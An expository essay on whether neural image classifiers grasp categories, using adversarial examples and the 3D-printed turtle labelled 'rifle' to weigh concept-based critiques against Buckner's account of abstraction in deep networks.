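# Do neural image classifiers understand the categories they label?

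## What an image classifier does, and the turtle it called a rifle

An image classifier is a computer program that scores a picture against every label on a fixed list, such as "box turtle", "rifle" or "espresso". Since about 2012 most classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. An automatic procedure sets the numbers in the chain by working through many photographs that people have already labelled, so no programmer has to write rules for telling a turtle from a rifle. Classifiers are usually judged by the share of new photographs they label correctly. On ImageNet, the standard collection, the best classifier had reached 91.0% by 2022, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of ordinary classifiers with ones that researchers have hardened against attack.

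A high score doesn't show whether a classifier understands the categories it labels in anything like the way a person understands what a turtle is. The best-known reason for doubt is a 3D-printed plastic turtle. People who look at it see a turtle, but its colouring made one of Google's classifiers label it a rifle. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes the turtle, which was first shown in October 2017.

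### From pixels to a label

The classifier in that experiment was Inception v3. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) describes its design. Its input is a colour picture 299 pixels wide and 299 high, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 268,203 numbers in all.

The first layer works on small patches. It takes a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, multiplies the 27 numbers in it by 27 weights and adds up the products. If the sum falls below a threshold, the layer passes on a zero; otherwise it passes on the sum. The layer has 32 such sets of weights and slides each of them across the whole picture, which yields 32 grids of 149 by 149 numbers. The next layer treats these grids as its own picture and does the same again. The network is 42 layers deep. Towards the end the grids are coarse and numerous, 2,048 of them at 8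 by 8, and the network condenses each to a single number. The last layer then computes 1,000 weighted sums of those 2,048 numbers, one for each label. These sums are the scores. A formula called the softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, so that they can serve as probabilities:

$$p(k) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i)}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of label $k$. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest value.

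How the network labels a photograph depends on its weights. Inception v3 has fewer than 25 million of them, and they start as random numbers. The training procedure feeds in labelled photographs and measures the error on each as $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the network gives to the photograph's label $y$. If that probability is 0.5, the error is 0.69; if it is 0.01, the error is 4.6. The procedure then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it.

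The slope of the error with respect to each label's score is the probability the network gave that label minus the probability it should have had. If a photograph of a box turtle gets a probability of 0.3 for "box turtle" and 0.1 for "rifle", the update pushes the "box turtle" score up with a strength of 0.7 and the "rifle" score down with a strength of 0.1. Szegedy and colleagues ran through their training photographs 100 times in this way, on 50 processors that each took 32 pictures at a time.

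### What the labels contain

The photographs came from the part of ImageNet used for a yearly contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 1,281,167 training photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, and between 732 and 1,300 photographs per label. The categories came from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning. The organisers searched for these words on image search engines, collected the results and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check them. A worker saw a set of candidate pictures with a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained the thing. A picture was kept only if a convincing majority of several workers voted for it. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that the workers only confirmed or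 rejected the proposed label and saw no alternatives. The labels are still mostly sound by the organisers' own standard, since they found five errors when they checked 1,500 test pictures by hand.

The workers had a definition of each category, but the training procedure receives only pictures, each with an index number between 1 and 1,000. If someone swapped the numbers for "box turtle" and "rifle" throughout the collection, training would run as before and produce an equally accurate network with those two outputs swapped.

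The index numbers also carry no information about which categories belong together. ImageNet's list has five labels for turtles, including "box turtle", "mud turtle" and "terrapin", but none for turtles in general, because the organisers chose labels so that none includes another. WordNet records that a terrapin and a box turtle are related, but the error formula doesn't use that information. To keep the network from becoming too confident, Szegedy and colleagues trained it towards a slightly blurred target, which gives nine tenths of the probability to the right label and spreads the last tenth evenly over all thousand labels. For a photograph of a box turtle, "terrapin" and "rifle" therefore each get 0.0001.

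The list is also peculiar. It has 120 dog breeds, 90 of which the organisers substituted for other categories in 2012 to test fine distinctions, while *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, counts three labels for types of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. A network that does well on ImageNet has learned the distinctions this particular list requires.

Nothing in the training procedure specifies what a turtle is, or even that it is an animal and remains one when painted. A network might still learn some of this from 1.3 million photographs, since turtles have a lot in common. But training keeps any pattern in the pixels that lowers the error, whether or not it has much to do with turtles.

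### How changes too small to see add up

The first sign that the patterns might be strange ones came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture $x$ that a classifier $f$ labelled correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest alteration $r$ that would produce it:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r) = l,$$

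with the condition that $x+r$ is still a valid picture. They found such alterations for every network and every picture they tried. For AlexNet, the network that had won the ImageNet contest in 2012, they display a set of altered photographs that look the same as the originals and that AlexNet labelled "ostrich" without exception. A fair share of their altered pictures also misled other networks, including some that had learned from a different set of examples.

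They called these pictures adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier changes its answer but people usually do not. The definition has to include people because, if they also called the altered turtle a rifle, the classifier would have made no mistake. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) includes the same condition in its definition.

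Random noise harms a classifier far less than alterations designed to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, but a classifier still got 51% right. Alterations designed to fool the classifier reduced its accuracy to 0%, though they were only about a sixteenth as strong.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a calculation to show how a targeted alteration can have such a large effect. In the simplest possible classifier, which has one layer, a label's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, $w \cdot x$. Adding an alteration $\eta$ changes the score to $w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$. If each input can move by at most $\varepsilon$, the most effective alteration moves every input by the full $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where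 it is negative. Each input's change then raises the score, so none cancels another. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$.

For a picture of the size that Inception v3 takes, $n$ is 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.007, which in the demonstration by Goodfellow and colleagues corresponded to the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Let the weights average 0.01 in size. Each input then contributes a mere 0.00007, and together they contribute

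$$0.007 \times 0.01 \times 268{,}203 \approx 18.8.$$

Under the softmax, when a label gains 18.8 points on a rival, its odds against that rival are multiplied by more than 100 million. If the same inputs moved by the same amount in random directions, their effects would almost entirely cancel, and with all weights at 0.01 the typical shift would be about 0.04 points. No single pixel has to change visibly, because so many pixels contribute to the shift.

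This example is simplified and linear, and its weight of 0.01 is only illustrative. Inception v3 has thresholds at every layer, so its scores are not plain weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work. Their version computes how the error changes with each input, then moves each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the error. On handwritten digits, with a much larger step of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, one type of deep network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered pictures.

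The recipe works, but that does not prove the explanation, and researchers still dispute the cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the output of trained networks bends more along the direction of the attack than along a random one, which is the reverse of what the linear account assumes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that networks represent more features than they have neurons. The features must then overlap, so an attacker can shift one of them by nudging many unrelated ones. Other researchers think the alterations draw on real patterns in the data that people cannot see.

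### The turtle

Early adversarial examples were fragile. *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017), a post by LabSix, the MIT group behind the turtle, shows a photograph of a tabby cat that the group had altered until Inception v3 labelled it guacamole. Rotating the altered picture slightly changes the label back to tabby cat. Some researchers had concluded that adversarial examples posed little danger outside the laboratory, since a real camera never captures an object twice from quite the same angle.

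Athalye and colleagues dealt with this by making the changes of angle part of the search. Rather than look for an alteration that works on one picture, they looked for one that works on average over a great many. They called the method Expectation Over Transformation. Let $x$ be the original colouring of the object, $x'$ the altered colouring and $y_t$ the label the attacker wants. Let $t$ be one way of turning a colouring into a picture: a certain pose, distance, background and lighting, drawn at random from a range $T$. The method looks for the colouring $x'$ that maximises

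$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_t \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\,\big\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \big\rVert_2\Big].$$

The first term is large when the classifier gives the wanted label a high probability. The second term penalises visible change, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. LAB is a way of coding colours in which distance roughly matches the difference people perceive. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the random poses and lighting.

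The program cannot average over every pose, so it averages over a sample. For three-dimensional objects, each step used 40 rendered views, at least eight of them new. For a fixed pose, each pixel in the rendered view is a weighted sum of the colours at points on the object's surface, plus a constant. The program can therefore calculate how changing the colour at each point would affect the classifier's output, and adjust the colour accordingly. This requires full access to the network's weights. For the objects they meant to print, the researchers also included camera noise, brighter and dimmer light, and the printer's colour errors in the range $T$.

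The classifier was a pretrained copy of Inception v3 with a top-1 accuracy of 78.0% on ImageNet, meaning its highest-scoring label was right for that share of test photographs. The wrong labels it was meant to be fooled into giving were drawn at random, so "rifle" was not chosen for any resemblance to a turtle.

The researchers ran the first two rounds of tests in simulation. In the first, they altered 1,000 flat photographs and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, lighting and noise. In the second, they used digital models of ten objects, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi. They made 20 altered versions of each object, each with a different target label, and tested each of the 200 versions in 100 random poses. They then printed two objects in full colour, the turtle with the target label "rifle" and a baseball with "espresso", and took 100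 photographs of each while walking around it. For the turtle, any of ImageNet's five turtle labels counted as correct.

| Test | Wanted label | Another wrong label | Correct label | Correct label, unaltered original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 70.0% |
| 200 three-dimensional cases, simulated | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% | 68.8% |
| Printed turtle, 100 photographs | 82% | 16% | 2% | 100% |
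| Printed baseball, 100 photographs | 59% | 31% | 10% | 100% |

The popular version of the result is stronger than this. LabSix wrote in its post that the turtle was classified as a rifle "at every viewpoint", and a caption in the paper repeats the phrase. MIT CSAIL, the university laboratory, used "no matter what angle" in its announcement, *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, and Vice reported much the same. But by the paper's own count, the classifier did not give the intended label to 18 of the 100 turtle photographs and 41 of the 100 baseball photographs. It did almost always fail to recognise the altered turtle as any kind of turtle, in 98 of the 100 photographs.

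The success rate also varied across the 200 simulated three-dimensional cases, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points and a long tail of cases where the attack worked poorly. Even without an attack, the classifier identified the randomly handled original objects correctly only about 70% of the time in simulation.

The argument depends partly on how much the altered objects still look like themselves, which the paper discusses only briefly. An alteration that works from every angle has to change the colours more than one that works from a single angle. The average colour change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for the three-dimensional cases than for the flat images. Athalye and colleagues concede that some of the changes are noticeable but say the object stays clearly identifiable. They report no experiment with human viewers, though this is hardly a serious gap for the turtle,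 since anyone can look at the photographs.

When the classifier missed the wanted label, it usually missed the true one as well, and often gave a label related to the wanted one. After "rifle", the most frequent label for the turtle was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". Its other labels for the baseball included "coffee" and "bakery". Since the error formula treats all wrong labels alike, the network must have learned the link between rifles and revolvers from the photographs. The experiment cannot show whether it learned that both are guns or only that both tend to come with dark metal and similar surroundings.

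Inception v3 is an old network, but newer ones share its weakness. The main remedy, which Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried, is to train on adversarial examples as well as ordinary pictures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists results for ImageNet classifiers trained in this general way. Eleven of them label between 70% and 79% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only between 39% and 54% when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. The protection also reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. In *VanillaBench*, even the most robust classifiers score between 4.6 and 15.1 percentage points below the median ordinary classifier.

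The printed turtle had the same shape, size and parts as the plain version, which the classifier had labelled correctly every time. Only the colouring was different. Three years earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues had written that correct labels on test data do not show that models "truly understand the tasks we have asked them to perform". Some go further and hold that nothing can recognise a turtle without knowing what kind of thing a turtle is. It is therefore disputed whether the classifier recognised a turtle even when it labelled the plain one correctly.

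## The view that recognising a thing requires knowing what kind of thing it is

People who deny that the classifier recognised a turtle usually appeal to concepts, the mental representations people use both to sort things and to reason about them.

1. When someone changes the colouring of a turtle, people go on seeing a turtle.
2. The best explanation is that people represent turtles as a kind of thing: an animal with a shell, a head and four limbs in a certain arrangement, which lives in a certain way and hatched from another turtle's egg. Colouring is a minor detail.
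3. The classifier changes its answer to "rifle" when only the colouring changes.
4. A classifier that represented turtles in this way would have kept its answer.
5. So the classifier has no such representation.
6. Recognising a turtle requires such a representation. So the classifier did not recognise the plain turtle either, although it gave the right label.

Steps 1 and 3 describe what happened. The dispute is over steps 2, 4 and 6. The view's best-known defenders argue for different steps, and some of them don't need the last one.

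### Concepts as models of the world

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) distinguish two approaches to intelligence in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. In pattern recognition, learning means finding features shared by examples with the same label. In model building, it means figuring out how some part of the world works, so that the learner can explain what it sees, imagine what it has not seen and plan. They hold that human thought is fundamentally model building. Training an ImageNet classifier fits their description of pattern recognition almost exactly.

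Lake and colleagues treat a concept as a model of a class of things that can be used for many tasks. In their example, an adult who sees a single picture of an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle with a platform, a post and handlebars can pick out other vehicles of the type, sketch new versions, divide the vehicle into its parts and invent a related one. A labelling test measures only the first of these abilities. For this reason, Lake and colleagues don't think high scores show that networks have learned what people learn, even though the best networks misread just 0.2% of handwritten digits, which is close to human accuracy.

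Their main evidence comes from unfamiliar letters. People and programs saw one example of a new character and had to pick out another example of it from similar characters. The best neural classifiers, after practice on five other alphabets, were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 4% for people. A program that Lake had helped to build matched the human score. It represents each character as a short procedure for drawing it, made up of pen strokes and the relations between them, so its concept of a letter includes how the letter is made. This supports the idea that knowing the cause of an image helps in recognising it. But letters have an unusually simple cause, a moving pen, and nobody has a comparably short procedure for producing something like a turtle.

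Another of their examples resembles the later case of the turtle. A network learned the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. After 924 hours of play, it scored less than a tenth as much as a professional who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached 96% of the professional's score, but they too needed far more practice than a person. Lake and colleagues also expected that changing the colour or appearance of the game's objects would ruin the network's play unless it was retrained. A person who knows that the game's birds are dangerous would play much the same if the birds turned green.

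Lake and colleagues base their account of the knowledge people start with on the work of the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. In her theory of core knowledge, infants have a basic grasp of a few domains, including physical objects. By two months, infants expect an object to go on existing when out of sight, to move along a continuous path, to hold together and not to pass through other objects. They use these expectations to divide a scene into separate things before they use colour and texture to do so. Lake and colleagues take no side on whether this knowledge is innate, but they stress that a child learning the word "turtle" already has it, whereas a classifier starts from random weights.

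Lake and Murphy (2021), in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, apply the same idea to words. They argue that a word points to a concept, which gives access to the rest of what a person knows. Someone who understands "knife" knows that the blade does the cutting, that a knife with a broken handle is still dangerous, and that a key can open a parcel instead. They doubt that a system can learn all this from labelled pictures, because pictures do not directly show functions and goals.

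They tested the idea informally on two systems. The first, a photograph captioner, had trained on about 1,600 scenes with suitcases, each with five human captions. It described new photographs of suitcases well, but it described a car with its bonnet open as a blue car with a suitcase on top, and it mistook a chest of drawers for luggage. The second was ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier that correctly labelled every one of their ordinary umbrella photographs. When they gave it photographs of animals sheltering under leaves and flowers, "umbrella" ranked 42nd among the 1,000 labels at best, and its median rank was 181st. In some pictures it ranked below such labels as "volcano" and "rotisserie".

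The suitcase errors are more informative than the umbrella result. ImageNet training rewards a network for giving a photograph's single label, and "tree frog" is a good answer for one of a frog under a leaf. Lake and Murphy admit that people might not call the leaf an umbrella unprompted, but point out that a person would find "umbrella" far more fitting than "volcano".

The psychologist Gary Marcus had made the general case years earlier, writing in 2012 that deep learning was a long way from including knowledge of "what objects are, what they are for, and how they are typically used". He repeated the criticism in Nautilus in 2018, citing the printed baseball and a newer finding by Michael Alcorn, Anh Nguyen and others, who had turned familiar objects into unusual positions and found that a network classified an overturned school bus as a snowplough. Marcus thinks the mistake shows that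 networks cannot tell an accidental association, such as the snow that often surrounds a snowplough, from a property essential to the category, such as having a plough. He proposes combining networks with symbols, explicit statements such as "dogs have noses" from which a program can draw inferences.

Marcus does not hold consistently to step 6, since in the same essay he calls deep learning a terrific tool for recognising objects. Alcorn's group comes closer to step 6, writing in a sentence Marcus quotes that networks "perform image classification well but are still far from true object recognition".

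Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who designs tests of abstraction for AI systems, calls the obstacle the "barrier of meaning", a phrase from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota. She thinks people make sense of a situation by drawing on what they know about how objects behave and what other people want. Systems without that knowledge can do well for a long time and then make a mistake no person would make.

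### The raccoon and the coffeepot

Step 2 relies on a theory of human concepts that Gregory Murphy (later Lake's co-author) and Douglas Medin proposed in 1985. Older theories described a concept as a list of features or a store of remembered examples, and explained categorisation by similarity. Murphy and Medin objected that similarity cannot determine which features count. Lake and colleagues repeat one of their examples: wood and money both burn, but people associate "flammable" much more closely with wood, because burning matters to what wood does and is used for. Explanations also connect features. People understand wings and feathers as part of how birds fly, rather than treating wings, feathers and flight as three separate facts.

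If this view is right, a feature's importance depends on what it explains as well as on how often it occurs. The psychologist Frank Keil has illustrated this with car tyres. Suppose every tyre anyone has seen is black, but only 95% are fully round because the rest are flat. Blackness is then the more reliable sign of a tyre, yet people treat roundness as more important because a tyre has to roll. A procedure that keeps whatever lowers the error on labelled photographs would not give roundness extra weight for that reason.

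Keil's best-known experiments, from 1989, tested whether people would put explanation ahead of appearance when the two conflict. *5.4 Knowledge*, a textbook chapter, describes the main story. Someone takes a raccoon, dyes its fur black with a white stripe down the middle, and implants a sac of foul-smelling material under its tail. Keil then showed a picture of a skunk, said the animal now looked like this, and asked what it was. Adults and older children answered that it was still a raccoon. In a companion story, someone alters a coffeepot until it looks and works like a bird feeder. People said it had become a bird feeder.

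The textbook puts the change in children's answers at about age 4, which is probably too early. Psychologists more often cite Keil's study as showing that children of about five mostly accepted that the raccoon had become a skunk, and that "raccoon" became the settled answer between about seven and ten. Other experiments do find some of this thinking in younger children. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* describes one in which preschoolers heard about a kangaroo that grew up among goats and consistently said it would be good at hopping rather than climbing.

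The usual explanation is that people assume an animal has an essence, a hidden inner property that makes it what it is and causes its visible features. Dyeing its fur doesn't change that essence. People don't assume a coffeepot has one, so they think changing what it looks like and does can change what it is. Gelman, a psychologist who has reviewed the evidence, describes essentialism as a rule of thumb that children and adults readily use in reasoning. She adds that the philosophical doctrine that things really have essences faces serious problems. People could still reason this way even if the doctrine were false.

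Psychologists disagree about how far this way of thinking extends. *Inductive generalization with familiar categories* contrasts the essentialist theory with a rival one, in which young children's inferences rest on similarity for both animals and artefacts. Keil has since qualified the link between kinds and essences. In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, Noyes and Keil (2020) told 240 American children aged 4 to 9 about an invented social group. The youngest assumed that the group's shared traits came from upbringing, while older children chose between upbringing and biology depending on which traits they had heard about. The study concerned groups of people, so it does not overturn the raccoon result, but it shows that children can treat a category as a real kind without assuming an essence.

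According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers now accept that people use typical features, remembered examples and explanatory theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* reports many objections to strong versions of the explanatory view, but credits it with a lasting influence. So there is good evidence that people have the sort of knowledge step 2 describes. But step 2 also requires that this knowledge is what keeps people's judgement steady when they look at the printed turtle, and Keil's experiments provide little evidence for that.

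His participants had heard the animal's history, and their answer went against the picture. Someone who saw the same picture without the story would say "skunk". The experiments therefore show that people can rely on knowledge of kinds over appearance when they have other information. Like the classifier, a person looking at a photograph of the printed turtle has only its appearance to go on.

### Whether the failure shows a missing concept

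Step 4 depends on the assumption that a system with the right representation would have passed the test. Since Noam Chomsky, linguists have distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. A tired proofreader who overlooks a misspelt "the" still knows how to spell it. Similarly, a classifier might have an adequate representation of turtles and still give the wrong answer under unusual conditions.

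The conditions were unusual, because Athalye and colleagues had calculated the turtle's colouring from the network's own weights. Nobody can do the same to a person, because nobody can read the strength of every connection in a human brain. Experimenters have shown people altered pictures, but they chose the alterations to fool networks rather than people. The turtle test therefore compares the classifier at its worst with human vision in more or less ordinary conditions.

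Inception v3 can only pick a label from its list, so it cannot answer "a turtle with odd markings" as a person could. If the altered colours raise the score for "rifle" above every other score, the network outputs "rifle", even if its earlier layers still detect a shell and four limbs. Finding out whether they do requires examining the network's internal activity, because the label alone does not show it.

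A defender of the argument can reply that an appeal to competence needs independent evidence. There is plenty for the proofreader, who can spell the word aloud and sees the mistake when someone points it out. For the classifier, the evidence is mostly a record of correct labels on ordinary photographs, which a mere pattern recogniser would also produce. More views of the turtle didn't help Inception v3 either, since it mislabelled the turtle from almost every angle.

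The stronger reply is that networks fail even when nobody is attacking them, as with the open car bonnet, which no one had designed to look like luggage. Marcus and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued about this over Alcorn's overturned vehicles. LeCun compared the odd poses to Picasso paintings, implying that the test was unnatural. Marcus answered in Nautilus that some of the pictures were real photographs.

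This answers the complaint about hostile conditions but doesn't settle what the network is missing. A network that has seen very few overturned buses may need more pictures of them, or knowledge that no number of pictures can supply. Lake and Murphy say that captioning systems fall short of people "likely because they lack conceptual knowledge", but they allow that video or simulated three-dimensional worlds might lead networks to richer representations. Lake and colleagues similarly expect that future networks may acquire intuitive physics and causal reasoning, whether from their designers or from training. None of these claims rules out a network that knows what a turtle is. Step 4 is best read as a claim about likelihood. A failure like the one with the turtle makes a human-like representation less probable, and failures without an attacker make it less probable still.

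### Whether knowledge of kinds keeps people steady

Another objection to step 2 is that people may see past the paint before they draw on any knowledge of turtles. Suppose someone printed an object that resembles nothing in particular and coloured it with the pattern that made the classifier label the turtle a rifle. People would presumably see the same lumpy shape as they did before it was coloured. They would have no concept of its kind to rely on, so something else must keep the pattern from misleading them.

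Early vision, the stage at which the visual system works out edges, surfaces and depth, is the obvious candidate for explaining why people recognise a turtle however it is painted. In 1999 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that this stage runs largely without help from what the viewer knows or believes. His standard evidence is visual illusions, such as two lines of equal length that still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. If early vision separates an object's shape from the markings on its surface, then it can pick out a turtle's shape under any paint without relying on what the person knows about turtles. That knowledge might supply the name and whatever else the person could say about turtles, but it would not explain why changing the paint doesn't disrupt recognition.

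Spelke's findings fit this objection surprisingly well. A two-month-old infant who divides a scene into solid, lasting objects knows nothing about turtles. The infant has a grasp of objects in general, which is very different from the knowledge of a particular kind of animal that step 2 attributes to people.

Lake and colleagues could reply that a visual system already does more than match patterns to labels if it treats an image as the product of a solid body, its markings and the light falling on it. They count the grasp of objects as a model of the world in its own right, and they cite theories on which perception itself works by modelling what produced the image. On this reply, Inception v3 still lacks something that people have, but what it lacks is knowledge of solid objects, which a system could have without knowing what a turtle is.

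Their account of speed also complicates step 2. Reasoning with a rich model is slow, but people grasp a new scene in a fraction of a second. Lake and colleagues suggest that the mind may learn fast routines that predict the model's result without running the model, and they give neural networks as an example of how such routines could work. If people recognise turtles this way, then at the moment of recognition they too are using a learned pattern recogniser, although a model helped to train it. They would differ from the classifier mainly in how they acquired the routine and in what they can fall back on when it fails.

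### The turtle is a toy

The argument also has a problem with its example. The printed turtle is a piece of plastic that someone made in the shape of a turtle. It did not hatch from an egg and has no organs, so by the standard that Keil's participants applied to the raccoon, it is not a turtle.

Children seem to respond to this difference. *Ontological Constraints in Children's Inductive Inferences* discusses experiments in which children had to say which other things share a dog's internal properties. They chose animals that looked unlike dogs and rejected toy animals that looked like dogs. One explanation is that they put toy animals and real ones in different basic categories of existence.

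Athalye and colleagues nevertheless counted ImageNet's turtle labels as correct for the print. That was reasonable, because the list has no label for a model turtle, though it does have one for teddy bears. But it means the experiment already judges correctness by appearance. A classifier that labels the plain print "turtle" meets that standard, and so do people who call it a turtle.

This problem affects step 2 most. In that step, people have a representation that includes the arrangement of parts, a way of living and an origin. The last two cannot explain why people still call the object a turtle, because the object has neither. That leaves the arrangement of parts, which is visible in the photograph. But "rifle" is wrong even judged by appearance alone, because the altered print has a shell and flippers and looks nothing like a gun. The experiment shows that Inception v3 could fail to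 recognise a visible shape, which is a more modest finding than that it did not know what sort of creature a turtle is.

Defenders can answer that seeing the object as a toy turtle takes more knowledge, since a person has to know what a turtle is and also that this isn't one. That is true of an adult who understands the toy fully, but less clear for a toddler who has seen turtles only as bath toys and in picture books and would name the object just as readily.

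The better answer is to choose other examples. The buses in Alcorn's real photographs were real buses. When a frog holds a leaf over its head in the rain, the leaf need not look much like an umbrella, so a person who sees the resemblance must be drawing on knowledge of what umbrellas are for. But that judgement takes some thought, and Lake and Murphy acknowledge that people may not make it unless someone asks. It is poor evidence about the quick recognition of a turtle, which, according to step 6, requires knowledge of kinds and functions.

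## The view that deep networks already form abstract categories

Cameron Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) tries to explain why neural networks sort photographs as well as they do, whereas Lake, Marcus and Mitchell ask what the networks lack. Buckner argues that the networks perform abstraction, which means they form representations that group the members of a category together despite differences in incidental features such as pose and lighting. Philosophers have appealed to this ability for centuries without explaining how it works. Buckner thinks deep convolutional networks, the family that includes Inception v3, show how a physical system can have it.

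### Locke's triangle and Hume's magic

Empiricist philosophers hold that ideas come from experience, which makes general ideas hard to explain. Every triangle a person has seen had a particular size and particular angles, yet people can think about triangles in general. John Locke admitted in 1690 that this was difficult, because the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene nor any other kind, but "all and none of these at once".

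In 1710, George Berkeley mocked the theory that people form abstract general ideas. He asked whether two children could not chat about their sugar-plums and rattles until they had "tacked together numberless inconsistencies" to form such ideas. He thought people reason about triangles by considering a particular one and letting it stand for the rest. David Hume agreed in 1739, but saw that something must bring suitable examples to mind. He credited "a kind of magical faculty in the soul", which he thought nobody could explain.

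Buckner finds three accounts of abstraction in this tradition and its successors. On Locke's account, the mind leaves out whatever varies from one triangle to the next and keeps what they share. But a learner would already have to know what to leave out. The shared features also look different each time, since the three sides vary in length and direction. A definition doesn't help a learner that starts from pixels, because "line" and "angle" are themselves general ideas.

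Berkeley and Hume preferred an account in which one example stands for all others of its kind. A proof about a drawing of a right-angled triangle covers every triangle only if it doesn't use the right angle, so the reasoner must already know which features of the drawing matter. The examples must also be varied enough. For centuries people thought it was necessarily true that parallel lines never meet, until Bernhard Riemann conceived of a consistent geometry in which they do.

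The third account is based on what stays the same under every change of a certain kind. For example, a pile has the same number of coins whatever order someone counts them in. This account works well in mathematics and logic, but probably no feature stays the same across all chairs. Buckner follows Ludwig Wittgenstein and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who held that members of everyday categories resemble one another in overlapping ways and that membership is a matter of degree.

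### Untangling the categories

Buckner keeps the idea of looking for what stays the same but replaces perfect sameness with tolerance, which comes in degrees. He explains how a system could acquire this tolerance by treating similarity as distance. A picture for Inception v3 is a list of 268,203 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Two pictures with nearly the same pixels are close together in this space.

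Similarity in pixel values is a poor guide to categories. By this measure, a cat seen from the front may be closer to a dog seen from the front than to the same cat seen from behind. Changes in pose, size and position tangle together the regions that different categories occupy in the space of possible images. In 2012 the neuroscientists James DiCarlo, Davide Zoccolan and Nicole Rust compared these tangled regions to sheets of paper crumpled into a ball. In their view, the visual system recognises objects by unfolding the sheets until it can separate them easily.

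A case with one dimension shows how simple arithmetic can do this. Suppose that on some measure the turtle pictures fall at −2 and 2 and the rifle pictures at −1 and 1. No single cut puts the turtles on one side and the rifles on the other. Now multiply each number $x$ by 1 and, separately, by −1, replace negative results with zero, and add the two outputs:

$$\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) = |x|$$

Both turtles land on 2 and both rifles on 1, so a cut at 1.5 separates them. The arithmetic has folded the line at zero. A layer of a real network makes many folds at once in a space with far more dimensions, and training determines where they go. The last layer of Inception v3 only compares weighted sums, so it can only make flat cuts, and the earlier layers have to transform the images so that flat cuts can separate the categories.

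More recent mathematical work supports this geometrical picture. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) shows that in wide networks, minimising the usual error formula for classifiers stretches the internal space near the boundary between two categories and compresses it well inside each one. Simulations with artificial data and handwritten digits agree. People similarly distinguish two stimuli more easily when a category boundary lies near them. But the derivation makes no assumption about what the categories are, so it explains how a network learns to separate any labelled groups, whether turtles and rifles or two arbitrary sets of pictures.

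### Filtering, thresholding and pooling

Buckner attributes the untangling to three operations, which a row of five pixels can illustrate, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright. A filter subtracts the left pixel from the right in each neighbouring pair, giving 1 where dark changes to bright, −1 where bright changes to dark, and 0 elsewhere. A threshold turns each −1 into 0, so only edges from dark to bright remain. Max-pooling then divides the results into pairs and keeps the larger number in each.

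| Row of pixels | After filter and threshold | After pooling in pairs | After pooling again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

Compared with the first row, the edge is one step to the right in the second row and one step to the left in the third. Each shift changes a single pixel. After pooling, the first two rows are identical, but the third differs because its edge has crossed from one pair into the other. Tolerance to shifts is therefore only partial at this stage. A second round of pooling makes all three rows identical, but it also removes all information about where the edge was. A network that pooled everything at once could not tell one arrangement of edges from another, so it could not represent shapes.

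Deep networks avoid this by alternating the operations. A layer of filters detects edges, pooling makes their positions less exact, and the next filters detect combinations of these roughly located edges, such as corners. Further layers can combine corners into figures in the same way. The design comes from biology. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in a cat's visual cortex that responded to an edge in one place, and others that responded to the same edge across a range of places. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in 1979 in the Neocognitron, an ancestor of today's classifiers.

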